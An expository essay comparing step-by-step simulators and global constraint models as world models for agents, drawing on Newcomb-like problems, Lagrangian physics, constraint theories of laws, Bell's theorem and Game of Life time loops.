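# Step-by-step simulators and global constraint systems as world models: which dependencies between choice and world an agent can represent

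## Two ways to build a model of the world

A world model is whatever an agent uses to work out how the world is and what would follow from its choices. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program, and the model can be a few equations or a large neural network. Most current uses of the term come from machine learning and are loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reports that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that produce observations and actions together. It defines a world model broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

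World models come in two formats. A step-by-step simulator, such as a program that forecasts the weather hour by hour, starts from a state of the world and computes each moment from the one before. A constraint model specifies relations that a whole course of events must satisfy, with no set order of computation. It sorts complete courses of events into possible and impossible, or likely and unlikely. The rules of sudoku are a constraint model because they determine whether a finished grid is valid, regardless of the order in which the solver filled the squares.

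An agent that plans with a model must also represent its own choice in that model, and the format may affect which dependencies between choice and world the model can capture. Some facts are correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it. For example, a good predictor may already have written down what the agent will do, and a second copy of the same program, running elsewhere, will probably decide the same way. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take such correlations into account when it chooses, but it can do so only if its model can represent them. A simulator seems poorly suited to this because it works out the past before it reaches the choice.

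### Histories, policies and the two formats

A history is a complete sequence from beginning to end, either of states of the world (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) or of what an agent sees and does (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ). Many papers also use "history" for the record up to the present, which is better called the record so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation it might meet, including situations that never come up and so aren't in the history. Zhu writes it as a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) for each action aₜ given the record so far, hₜ; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

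A simulator in its barest form is a starting state s₀ and a rule P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ), which gives the probability of each next state from the present one. Simulators for agents usually have an extra slot, so that the rule becomes P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The slot is an action input: a place where someone supplies the agent's choice from outside and the model does not predict it. Running the rule from start to finish gives a probability for every history of states, given the actions supplied:

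P(s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).

Zhu also counts models without the action input as world models, such as a program that learns from videos to predict the next frame. Such a program averages over whatever the people in the videos tended to do, which limits its use for planning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, has a stricter definition. It lists the action input among three properties that separate a world model from other predictive models, on the ground that an agent must be able to work out what would happen if it turned left instead of right.

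The clearest definition of a constraint model comes from control theory. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems starts from the set W of all outcomes one could conceive of before modelling anything. A model, which he calls "an exclusion law", is a subset B of W containing the outcomes that can happen. For an electrical resistor, W is the set of all pairs of a voltage V and a current I, and Ohm's law keeps the pairs with V = RI, where R is the resistance. When the model concerns change over time, the members of B are whole trajectories. On this view, Newton's second law keeps the pairs of a complete path and a complete record of forces that are consistent with each other.

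He has a physical reason for refusing to mark some variables as inputs. The equation for heat spreading along a metal bar relates the bar's temperature to the heat flowing into or out of it. If a heater supplies the heat, the heat flow looks like the input. If the bar is radiating, its temperature drives the heat flow, so the temperature looks like the input. The equation is the same in both cases.

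The graded version of a constraint model gives each history h a weight w(h) of zero or more, and divides by the total weight to get a probability P(h). (The phrase "constraint-based" also names a family of statistical methods that infer causal graphs from patterns of independence in data. Those methods are something else.)

If nobody supplies an action from outside, a step-by-step simulator and a global constraint system can represent the same distributions over histories. Running a simulator produces a distribution over histories. In the other direction, the chain rule of probability splits any distribution over histories into steps, P(s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀) × P(s₂ | s₀, s₁) and so on, so a simulator can generate the same histories one state at a time, with the same probabilities. In practice, each step may depend on the entire record so far and not just on the last state, and the step probabilities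 may take a great deal of computation, because each one sums over all the ways the history could end.

### The predictor's bit

A toy example shows the difference an action input makes. A predictor writes down a bit b, its prediction of the bit a that an agent will later pick without having seen b. The predictor is always right, so a = b, and it writes 0 and 1 equally often.

A constraint model represents this as a list of allowed pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). A simulator with an action input first draws b, then takes a as input. Since the input can be anything, half of all runs end in a mismatch, and the model has lost the fact that a equals b. A joint model, which predicts the agent's own actions together with everything else, keeps that fact. It has the form P(b)P(a | b), where P(a | b) is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise.

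| Prediction b | Choice a | List of allowed pairs | Simulator with a supplied | Joint model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | allowed | 1/2, if a = 0 is supplied | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | excluded | 1/2, if a = 0 is supplied | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | excluded | 1/2, if a = 1 is supplied | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | allowed | 1/2, if a = 1 is supplied | 1/2 |

The formula P(b)P(a | b) does not mean that the prediction controls the choice, because P(a)P(b | a) is the same distribution written the other way round. Similarly, Zhu points out that a robot system can predict an action and then the observation that follows, or predict the observation first and then infer which action led to it, and the joint distribution is the same.

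An infallible predictor also doesn't need anything to run backwards in time. Suppose the starting state contains a bit d, a fact about the agent that determines its choice. The predictor examines the agent and copies d into b. The agent's later decision sets a to d. Every step depends only on earlier steps, and a = b in every run. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses a general form of this device, in which a state of the world hidden from the agent influences both what the agent does and what it then observes.

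With money added, the example becomes Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, but agents who take only the opaque box nearly always find the million dollars in it.

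In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same agent each choose, without contact, to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Because they are copies, they will almost certainly choose alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents the dilemma with two copies of an AI agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it with two people who are psychological twins.

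Both are Newcomb-like problems, decisions in which the act or the agent's policy is correlated with something the act does not cause. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by the effects of intervening to perform it, and recommends taking both boxes and defecting. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what is probable given that the agent performs it, and recommends taking one box and cooperating. If the stakes are high enough, the two theories disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect. Everitt and colleagues mention employers guessing which employees they can trust, and add that a predictor with access to an AI's source code could be much more accurate.

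Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the disagreement to the two ways of splitting up the joint distribution. Someone who takes one box assumes that the predictor fixes P(b | a), its accuracy, while the agent fixes P(a). Someone who takes both assumes that the predictor fixes P(b), while the agent sets the probabilities for a independently of b. Wolpert and Benford show that these assumptions can't be held together. For example, if the agent picks 1 with probability 3/4 regardless of b, and b is 1 with probability p, then the bits agree with probability 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, which is at most 3/4, so the predictor can't be perfectly accurate. They take this to dissolve the paradox, since one only has to specify which game is being played. But a person facing the boxes still has to decide which assumption to build into a model.

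### The argument that simulators leave something out

The suspicion about simulators can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. A step-by-step simulator fixes everything before the choice without reference to the choice.
2. The choice enters the simulator from outside.
3. A model represents a dependence between the choice and some other thing only if supposing a different choice changes what the model gives for that thing.

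The only dependence a simulator can represent is therefore how later things depend on the choice. We call the kind of difference in the third premise a choice-world dependence.

The conclusion follows from the product formula above. To get the simulator's probability for everything up to and including sₜ, we sum over all later states. Each later factor then adds up to 1 and drops out. Since the choice aₜ appears only in those later factors, the probability is the same whichever action we supply. In the example, b has probability 1/2 of being 1 whether a is 0 or 1.

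A twin who acts at the same moment as the agent is slightly awkward to model. A modeller could write the twin's act into the next state sₜ₊₁ and let it depend on the agent's action aₜ. The numbers would be right, but the model would wrongly represent the twin as reacting to the agent.

So any dispute has to be about the premises, which depend on two separate properties of a model: whether it is ordered in time, and whether it takes the agent's choice as an outside input or predicts it. The argument works only if the model is ordered in time and takes the choice as an outside input.

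A model can run in time order and still predict the choice, as the simulator with the hidden bit d does. Conditioning on a = 1 means keeping only the histories in which a = 1 and rescaling their probabilities. In all of those histories, b = 1. Conditioning on a = 0 likewise leaves only histories in which b = 0. The model therefore represents the dependence between the choice and the earlier prediction without computing anything out of order. A defender of CDT will object that conditioning is the wrong way to suppose a choice, and that we should instead intervene on a, setting it from outside so that it no longer carries information about its causes. Intervening cuts the link from d to a and leaves b unchanged. The third premise does not specify whether supposing a choice means conditioning or intervening.

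A model can also drop the order in time and keep the choice as an input. If two bits must satisfy a = b, setting a = 1 leaves only the allowed pair (1, 1), so b = 1. Willems proves that in linear systems of differential equations with time as the only independent variable, one can always divide the variables into free inputs and outputs that the inputs and initial conditions determine. There is often more than one such division. Ohm's law gives the current from the voltage or the voltage from the current, and a = b gives either bit from the other. The weakness of this approach is that the list of allowed pairs does not specify which bit is free, so treating b as the one that adjusts requires an assumption from outside the list.

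*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of states a model needs can depend on where the actions come from, even when every model runs forward in time. In its example, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, the other leaves it alone, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. A model that must accept any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, since the agent might leave the bit alone indefinitely and keep gathering evidence about it. When the environment is connected to a particular controller, which never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, five states are enough to predict the actions and observations together.

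A real agent's choice may not come from outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. For Alexei the world is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can try out inputs. Emmy has no such function, because her action is itself a fact about her environment. Treating the action as an input therefore fits Alexei exactly but is at best a convenient fiction for Emmy. Predicting the action has its own difficulty. If a joint model is certain that the agent will pick 1, then P(a = 0) is zero, and the probability of b given a = 0 is zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action nonzero probability, even though the agent's actual policy is deterministic. Baltieri and colleagues instead have their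 model return a special failure symbol when queried about an action the controller never takes.

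## Physical laws that run forward and laws that hold all at once

Physicists use both laws that run forward and laws that hold all at once, often for the same system, and some ask which kind is closer to the way nature works. The dispute matters for agents because it shows what a model must hold fixed to answer a "what if" question. In the case of Bell's theorem, the dispute is about whether an experimenter's choice could be correlated with an earlier state of the world.

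Wharton (2012), in *The Universe is not a Computer*, calls the step-by-step format the Newtonian schema, a name he takes from the physicist Lee Smolin. One represents the present as a mathematical state, applies a dynamical law to get a later state, and translates the result into a prediction. In Wharton's alternative, the Lagrangian schema, one fixes some quantities at both the beginning and the end of a stretch of time, and a rule about the whole stretch gives the values in between. In classical mechanics the rule concerns the action, a number calculated for each complete path by adding up the Lagrangian (kinetic energy minus potential energy) over time. A particle takes a path whose action is stationary, which means that slight changes to the path, with its ends kept in place, do not change the action to first order. In simple cases this is the path with the least action.

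Fermat's principle, that light takes the quickest route between two points, applies to the whole path at once. Light is slower in water than in air, so a ray from a lamp to a coin at the bottom of a pool bends at the surface and covers a little more of its route in air than a straight line would. Given the positions of the lamp and the coin, the principle determines the angle at which the ray leaves the lamp. Snell's law of refraction describes the same bend in the forward format, by relating the angle at which the ray meets the surface to the angle at which it continues. Given the lamp's position and the ray's starting angle, Snell's law determines where the ray reaches the bottom.

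### A particle at three moments

Take a free particle on a line, with positions x₀, x₁ and x₂ at three successive moments. It has no potential energy, so its action is proportional to the sum of its squared steps:

(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₂ − x₁)².

With the ends fixed at x₀ = 0 and x₂ = 2, the sum of squared steps is x₁² + (2 − x₁)². Its derivative, 2x₁ − 2(2 − x₁), is zero at x₁ = 1, where the sum is 2. A detour through 1.5 would give 2.5. The forward calculation starts at 0 with velocity 1 and adds 1 at each step, which also gives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The two methods agree because setting the derivative to zero gives x₁ − x₀ = x₂ − x₁, which is the law that a free particle keeps its velocity.

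What would have happened if x₁ had been 1.5? The law requires only that the two steps be equal, so the answer depends on what else we hold fixed.

| Held fixed | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | Are the steps equal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The past, and the velocity after x₁ | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No (1.5, then 1) |
| Both ends | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | No (1.5, then 0.5) |
| The law, and the velocity at x₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
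| The law, and the final position | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Yes |

The first answer is natural in the forward format because a simulation has already produced x₀ by the time it reaches x₁, so overriding x₁ changes only what comes later. In the two-ended format, both ends are fixed and the particle needs a kick in the middle to arrive on time, which makes the second answer natural.

The third answer, in which the past is different, comes from a method of the philosopher Tim Maudlin, which Dorst (2025) describes in *Productive Laws in Relativistic Spacetimes*. One picks a moment, changes its state as little as possible to make the supposition true, and then runs the laws forward or backward from there. Dorst points out that the laws serve as rules of inference in such reasoning, and it doesn't matter which way they run. Evidential decision theory supposes a choice by conditioning on it, while causal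 decision theory does so by intervening, and these two methods also differ in what they hold fixed.

The two-ended format can also take an outside input at the end. Suppose x₀ stays at 0 and an experimenter picks x₂. Then x₁ = x₂/2, so picking 2 puts the particle at 1 and picking 4 puts it at 2. The earlier value x₁ depends on a later choice made outside the model. A simulator with an action input can't represent this, because it would have to compute x₁ before the experimenter had supplied x₂.

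Wharton reports toy models in the Lagrangian schema that have no dynamical counterpart. This is compatible with the chain rule, which splits any distribution over histories into steps. The rule needs a complete distribution, and there isn't one as long as the end of the history is an open input.

For a classical particle, such a dependence has no practical use. Anyone who knows x₀ and x₁ can work out the velocity and then x₂, so x₂ is no longer open to choice. Wharton thinks quantum particles are different. The uncertainty principle rules out knowing both the initial position and the initial velocity exactly, and he treats the missing initial data as real quantities that also depend on the final measurement.

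A constraint model still needs a procedure for finding its solutions, and on an ordinary computer that procedure runs in steps. Stepney (2014), in *Local and global models of physics and computation*, compares two kinds of programming language. A program in Fortran or C is a sequence of commands that change stored values, and in a forward simulation the commands follow the order of the physical events. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer can instead state a condition, such as that a particle's path has least action, and leave the search to the machine. The machine may then try one candidate path after another, each covering the whole time period, so the steps of the search don't correspond to moments in the particle's motion. A brain or computer that works step by step can therefore use a model that isn't a step-by-step simulator.

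Most textbooks treat the Newtonian and Lagrangian schemas as equivalent, since one can derive the forward equations of motion from the action. Wharton replies that the equations are only the middle part of the Newtonian schema, and that the inputs and outputs differ. Maghsoudi and Taheri Khorramabadi (2023), in *Exploring the Lagrangian Schema in Meeting Expectations*, add that the Newtonian version treats forces as basic, while the Lagrangian version treats energies as basic. They also cite calculations in which the Lagrangian version predicts chaos and the Hamiltonian version, a forward format built on total energy, does not. The difference in inputs is a better argument against equivalence than this mismatch, because the calculations use approximations to general relativity that drop the higher-order terms, which makes them weak evidence that the exact theories differ.

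As Maghsoudi and Taheri Khorramabadi explain it, Smolin objects that the split between laws and initial conditions comes from the laboratory, where an experimenter stands outside a small system, sets its initial conditions in various ways and times it with an outside clock. The universe happens only once and nobody outside it sets its initial conditions, so Smolin doubts that the split applies to it. The experimenter is in the same position as Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's essay.

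### The block universe, and choices inside it

The block universe view holds that the past, the present and the future are equally real. Its main support is special relativity, in which observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now and no physical fact makes one of them right. The view does not imply that laws must apply to the entire four-dimensional block at once, though it is easy to infer this from it.

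Even if all times are real, as in a block universe, laws could still produce later states from earlier ones. The printed log of a simulation shows every time step side by side, although the program computed each line from the one before. Maudlin holds that all times are real and that laws produce later states. Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, find this surprising, and Letertre, in *Non-Humean laws of nature without spacetime*, thinks that production and a block universe fit badly together, but the two views can still be consistent. Dorst argues that a block universe removes the need for productive laws, which is a reason to drop them but not a proof that they are impossible. Humeans, named after David Hume, can instead accept the block and deny that laws govern it. For them, laws are the best short summary of what happens.

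The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Timeless Control* (2008) that a block universe leaves room for choice, because nobody can compute the future from the past without also computing the present, which includes the person deciding. Many people worry that it leaves no such room, and he attributes this worry to mixing two ways of speaking. Someone who calls the future "already" fixed pictures a time before the choice when something wrote down both the choice and, separately, its outcome. As a causal graph, this picture has determinism at the top, with one arrow to the past, another to the future, and no arrow between them. If that graph were right, a different choice would make no difference.

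His example is a lamp that is off at 7:00 and on at 7:02 because someone flipped the switch at 7:01. The lamp changes between those times, but its state at exactly 7:02 never changes. The person still controls that state, because the flip is part of what determines it.

To work out what would have happened otherwise, Yudkowsky performs surgery on the causal graph at 7:00, which changes the part at 7:30 and leaves the earlier part alone. This corresponds to the first row of the table. The block itself gives no reason to prefer that row, since it contains one actual history and no instructions for altering it. Yudkowsky concedes something close to this when he writes that counterfactuals are not observable and exist only as mathematical properties of causal diagrams.

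### Laws as constraints on whole histories

The view that laws are global constraints is a separate claim, about what laws do. In *Laws of Nature as Constraints*, Adlam (2021) starts from the set of all "mosaics", which are complete distributions of properties over space and time. A constraint is a subset of these mosaics, and it holds if the actual mosaic belongs to the subset. Formally, this is Willems's definition of a model, but Adlam uses it for something nature imposes rather than something an engineer writes down.

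Adlam allows for chance by treating a law as a probability distribution over constraints. We can picture one constraint being drawn for each law, with the actual mosaic having to lie in the overlap of all the constraints drawn. A non-probabilistic law puts all its probability on one constraint. Adlam doesn't attach the probabilities directly to mosaics because a law against faster-than-light signals, for example, requires the actual mosaic to belong to a certain set but needn't make any member of that set likelier than another.

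This definition does not favour neighbours in space or time. Adlam considers a constraint that contains only two mosaics, which differ at only two points of spacetime. Anyone who observes one point then knows what happens at the other, however far away or long ago it is. The predictor's bit has the same structure. In the John Templeton Foundation's *The Sudoku Universe*, Adlam too compares such laws to the rules of sudoku.

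Chen and Goldstein independently arrived at a similar view, which they call minimal primitivism. On this view, laws are facts that nothing deeper explains, and they govern by limiting what is physically possible. They can take any form. Simplicity is a guide to finding the laws, and a long list of permitted histories would be hard to accept as a law, but simplicity isn't part of what makes something a law.

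The main attraction of treating laws as constraints is the range of laws this admits. The Past Hypothesis, for example, proposes that the universe had very low entropy at one end of time. The actual history can be required to satisfy this constraint along with the dynamical laws, even though the hypothesis can't produce anything from an earlier state. Einstein's equation for gravity relates the geometry of spacetime to the matter in it. In empty space it splits into ten equations; six describe change over time and four restrict what any single moment can be like. Physicists can recast the theory as evolution from an initial state, but Chen and Goldstein note that such versions often discard solutions, including those with time loops. In the electrodynamics of John Wheeler and Richard Feynman, each charged particle responds half to the past motion of the other particles and half to their future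 motion, so an initial state in the usual sense is not enough to start from.

### Objections to constraint laws

Maudlin objects that a law should explain events, and that it does so by showing how an event arose from what came before. Dorst illustrates this with a flagpole. Given the sun's height in the sky, we can calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length, or the shadow's length from the pole's height, but the pole explains the shadow and not the reverse. Production captures this difference because it has a direction, which a bare constraint lacks.

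Chen and Goldstein answer that a law can explain an intricate pattern by deriving it from a simple rule. They imagine a world whose matter forms the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape generated by the rule z² + c. Discovering the rule would explain the pattern even if the rule had nothing to do with time. This seems right about patterns, but it doesn't account for the flagpole. Adlam (2025) does more to meet the objection in *Constraints and Causal Powers*, proposing that global constraints govern the world and that causes are useful local patterns we extract from them as conditional statements. The direction from pole to shadow would then belong to the extracted patterns and not to the fundamental laws.

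Production is hard to reconcile with relativity. In Newton's physics, the input to a law is the state of the whole world at one moment. In special relativity, Dorst argues, infinitely many slices through spacetime contain any given event, each could serve as "the world at that moment", and nothing in the geometry makes one of them special. A defender of production can stipulate a preferred slicing, but Dorst thinks the view then loses most of its intuitive appeal.

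Another objection is that nobody has explained what "constraining" is. Meacham (2025), in *Constraint Accounts of Laws*, discusses a dilemma from Walter Ott. If constraining is a kind of causing, laws seem to be the wrong sort of thing to do it. If it is weaker than causing, the view may be no different from the Humean one, on which laws only describe. Meacham accepts that constraining is weaker but denies that this makes the view Humean. Two worlds could contain exactly the same events, including a single coin toss that lands heads, although the chance of heads was 0.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. Unlike a Humean, a constraint theorist can accept that these worlds differ. Letertre tentatively defends constraints against the related charge that they are too thin to explain anything. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025) uses constraints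 as explanations. If two things cannot exist in the same world, that is already part of the reason why one of them doesn't suddenly appear next to the other.

Meacham's own criticisms are more technical, and two of them bear on agents. The first is about chances. Suppose one law gives A a chance of 0.5 and another gives B a chance of 0.3. Adlam's account doesn't settle the chance that both occur, which is 0.15 if the laws are independent and could otherwise be anything from 0 to 0.3. It also doesn't easily accommodate chances that depend on circumstances, such as a coin's chance of heads, which is 0.5 before the toss and 1 after it has landed heads. Meacham recommends chances with two arguments, an outcome and a background condition, and builds his own account on comparisons of how likely one thing is given another. A planning agent needs the same form, because it must compare the chances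 of an outcome given each of its possible acts.

The second concerns when two laws are the same law. On Adlam's and Meacham's accounts, laws that allow the same histories with the same probabilities are identical, so the Newtonian and Lagrangian versions of classical mechanics are one law in two notations. Chen and Goldstein can count them as two. The difference matters for an agent because the set {(x₀, x₁, x₂) : x₁ − x₀ = x₂ − x₁} is the same in both versions and contains no information about which of the four rows in the table answers the "what if" question. If a law is only a set of histories, that information has to come from somewhere else.

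### Bell's theorem and the experimenter's choice

In one well-known case, physicists have had to consider whether an experimenter's choice might be correlated with the earlier state of what is being measured. A source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. In each laboratory, an experimenter chooses one of two detector settings, 0 or 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1. The two chosen settings are x and y, and λ is the hidden state of the particles, meaning everything about them that helps determine the results.

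The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that two assumptions limit how strongly the results can be correlated. The first is locality: the result in each laboratory depends only on λ and on the setting there. The second is independence of settings:

P(λ | x, y) = P(λ).

The usual version of the limit is the CHSH inequality of 1969, whose name comes from the initials of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. By locality, each λ fixes four numbers: the results A₀ and A₁ that the first laboratory would get at its two settings, and B₀ and B₁ for the second. (If there is any further randomness, we can count it as part of λ.) Now consider

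A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. S, the same combination of average products, must therefore lie between −2 and 2. This last step requires independence, because the four averages come from runs with four different pairs of settings, and we can combine them only if λ has the same distribution in all four. Quantum mechanics predicts that S can reach 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly found values above 2.

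A simulator with an action input has measurement independence built in, because it draws the hidden variable λ before it accepts the measurement settings x and y. Most physicists keep this assumption and give up something else, such as locality or the idea that each measurement has a single result. A minority relax independence instead, and they have to relax it by only a surprisingly small amount.

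A toy model shows how small the dependence between the settings and the hidden state can be. For a high S, the product of the two results should be +1 for every pair of settings except (1, 1), where it should be −1. No hidden state gives the required product for all four pairs, but each of the following states does so for three.

| Hidden state | A₀ | A₁ | B₀ | B₁ | Settings (x, y) at which it fails |
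| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ₁ | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | (0, 0) |
| λ₂ | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | (0, 1) |
| λ₃ | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| λ₄ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |

If each state has probability 1/4 whatever the settings, the product is right three times in four, so each pair of settings contributes 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 to S, and S = 2. To reach S = 2√2, each pair must contribute about 0.707, which means the product must be wrong with probability 0.146. This happens if the state that fails at the chosen settings has probability 0.146 and the other three have probability 0.285 each. When the experimenters choose a different pair, only 0.285 − 0.146, or about 14 per cent, of the probability has to move from one hidden state to another.

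The physicist Michael Hall proved in 2010 that the same 14 per cent is enough for a local model to reproduce all the spin correlations of a standard entangled pair, at any settings. If the experimenters use the four pairs of settings equally often, the settings in the toy model carry less than a twentieth of a bit of information about λ, whereas the predictor's bit carries a full bit about the agent's choice. The hidden state is a very poor predictor of the settings. Given λ₁, a forecast that the settings will not be (0, 0) is right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent by chance.

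Two main kinds of model account for the dependence, and they correspond to the two ways around the argument against simulators. In a superdeterministic model, a common cause in the past shapes both λ and the experimenters' choices. Everything runs forward in time, and the choices are among the things the model predicts, as with the hidden bit d that the predictor copied. In a retrocausal model, the choices can remain outside inputs, and the earlier λ depends on them. Wharton's model is retrocausal, but he rejects the idea that an influence travels backward in time. In his model, the actual measurement is a condition on the far boundary, and the law fits everything in between to both ends, as x₁ = x₂/2 does for the particle. He considers it an advantage that the state then doesn't have to cover every measurement someone might have made, a requirement that grows exponentially with the number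 of particles.

The standard objection to all these models is that they need fine-tuning, as the toy model shows. As it stands, the model would let the laboratories signal to each other. When x = 1, the first laboratory gets +1 in 57 per cent of runs if y = 0 and in 43 per cent if y = 1, so its results alone would reveal the distant setting. To prevent this, the hidden state must also include a shared coin that reverses all four results half the time. The coin has to be exactly fair, since any bias would allow some signalling. Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens showed in 2015 that every classical causal model that violates Bell's inequality without permitting signals needs some exact balance of this sort.

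Superdeterminism also has to explain why the correlations persist when experimenters let almost anything pick the settings. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues used light from distant quasars to pick them and still found a violation of Bell's inequality. A common cause would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago, and its effects would have had to stay coordinated ever since. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) reviews a philosophical version of this objection. If the quantum correlations hold only because the universe started in a special state, then the laws of quantum mechanics depend on initial conditions and are more complicated than fundamental laws should be. The reply is that superdeterminists are looking for a deeper theory that would derive the behaviour of λ from simple dynamics, as statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of gases from the motion of particles. No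 one has such a theory yet, so the reply does not yet answer the objection.

Defenders of all-at-once laws have a somewhat better reply. Adlam grants that one can always rewrite a retrocausal law as a forward one by adding hidden variables or tuning the initial state, but reports arguments that in some cases the rewritten law breaks the symmetry between past and future or contains unexplained coincidences. On this view, part of the fine-tuning comes from rewriting the law in forward form. Adlam also suggests that the ban on signalling could itself be a law, in which case the fairness of the coin would follow from it. Someone who thinks constraints can't explain anything will object that calling the ban a law still leaves the coincidence unexplained.

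Even if independence fails, the experimenters can't exploit that the way someone facing Newcomb's boxes might hope to. With the fair coin in place, each laboratory's own results are +1 half the time whatever anyone chooses, and the pattern appears only when the two laboratories compare records afterwards.

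## Worlds with loops, and whether choices in them can be free

The argument that simulators leave something out assumes that a simulator determines everything that happens before a choice without using the choice itself. If a later event helped determine an earlier one, such a simulator would seem certain to get the earlier event wrong. Worlds where later events help determine earlier ones are easy to define on paper, so they make a good test of the assumption. They also raise the question of whether anyone living in them could choose freely.

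### A cell that takes its state from the future

In *Causal Universes*, Yudkowsky (2012) builds a tiny world with a loop from John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with two living neighbours keeps its state, a cell with three becomes or stays alive, and any other cell becomes or stays dead. Yudkowsky uses a 4-by-4 grid that lasts three ticks, with one change to the rules. At tick 2, the cell in row 2, column 2 takes its state from the same cell at tick 3 instead of from its neighbours at tick 1.

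A program can no longer compute the cells in order of time, because it needs tick 3 to finish computing tick 2 and tick 2 to compute tick 3. It can still use the rules as constraints, checking every candidate history and discarding those that break a rule. The grid at one tick takes 16 bits to describe, so a whole history takes 48, and there are 2⁴⁸ candidates, or about 281 trillion. Yudkowsky notes that a cluster of ordinary processors could check them all for a world this small.

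The same start can allow more than one history. Suppose that the only living cells at tick 1 are the first three in row 2. At tick 2 the cells directly above and below the time-travelling cell come alive, and its other neighbours are dead. The time-travelling cell then has two living neighbours, so it keeps its state from tick 2 to tick 3, whatever that state is. If it is alive, the row of three turns into a column and back into a row, as in ordinary Life. If it is dead, the whole grid is empty at tick 3. Both histories obey every rule, so the rules and the start together don't determine what happens, even though each rule is deterministic.

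The search is also easier than the figure of 281 trillion suggests. Under the ordinary rules, the start and a guess about the time-travelling cell at tick 2 determine everything else, so each start leaves only two candidates to check. If the cell has two living neighbours at tick 2, both candidates pass. If it has three, only the candidate with the cell alive passes, and with any other number, only the candidate with it dead does. Every start therefore has at least one consistent history, but not every rule guarantees this. If the cell took the opposite of its later state, the start with three living cells would have no consistent history, since a cell alive at tick 2 would be alive at tick 3 and so would have to be dead at tick 2.

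A fixed point is an assignment of values that satisfies a set of mutually dependent rules all at once. In *Time Travel and Computing* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes the simplest loops as electronic components that send their output back in time to their own input. If the component is an amplifier, which passes on whatever it receives, the loop has two fixed points, 0 and 1. If it is an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, the loop has none. Baumeler (2019), in *Causal loops*, matches these cases to two old puzzles. Like the inverter loop, the story of a traveller who kills a grandfather before the traveller's parent is born has no consistent history. Like the amplifier loop, the story of someone who finds a novel by the bed one morning and, years later, carries it back in time to the same spot has too many, since any text would be consistent.

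Yudkowsky contrasts these loops with time machines that can change the past, which are easy to simulate. A program saves the state of the world as it runs. When somebody travels back an hour, it loads the state from an hour ago, inserts the traveller and continues. Dates repeat within the story, but the program always computes the next state from ones it already has. This forward method has difficulty only with a world that has a single, self-consistent history.

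### Rebuilding a loop in forward order

Defenders of simulators have a strong reply based on the chain rule, which splits any distribution over finite histories into forward steps, whatever produced it. A program can therefore reproduce even a world with a loop one state at a time. For Yudkowsky's grid, the program is short. It computes the other fifteen cells at tick 2 in the usual way and counts the living neighbours of the time-travelling cell. If there are three, it makes the cell alive. If there are two, it tosses a coin, and otherwise it makes the cell dead. It then computes tick 3 from tick 2. The program produces exactly the histories that pass the filter, without using any later state to compute an earlier one.

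The forward version does need odds for the coin. A list of permitted histories contains no probabilities, so somebody has to add weights. The weights can also affect the beginning of the history. If all consistent histories count equally, a start that permits two of them is twice as likely as a start that permits one. The simulator still draws the start first, but with probabilities worked out from complete histories. The forward rule is also less local than the original. An ordinary cell's next state depends on the cell and its eight neighbours, while the time-travelling cell's state at tick 2 now depends on the whole grid at tick 1.

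An even more general method needs no cleverly designed rules. The simulator draws an entire history at the start, with the right probability, and hides it in the starting state as a kind of destiny. It then reveals the next line of that history at each step. The hidden bit d in the first section, which the predictor copied and which later fixed the agent's choice, is a destiny for a single choice. This method can simulate any distribution over finite histories, so it can reproduce any correlation within one.

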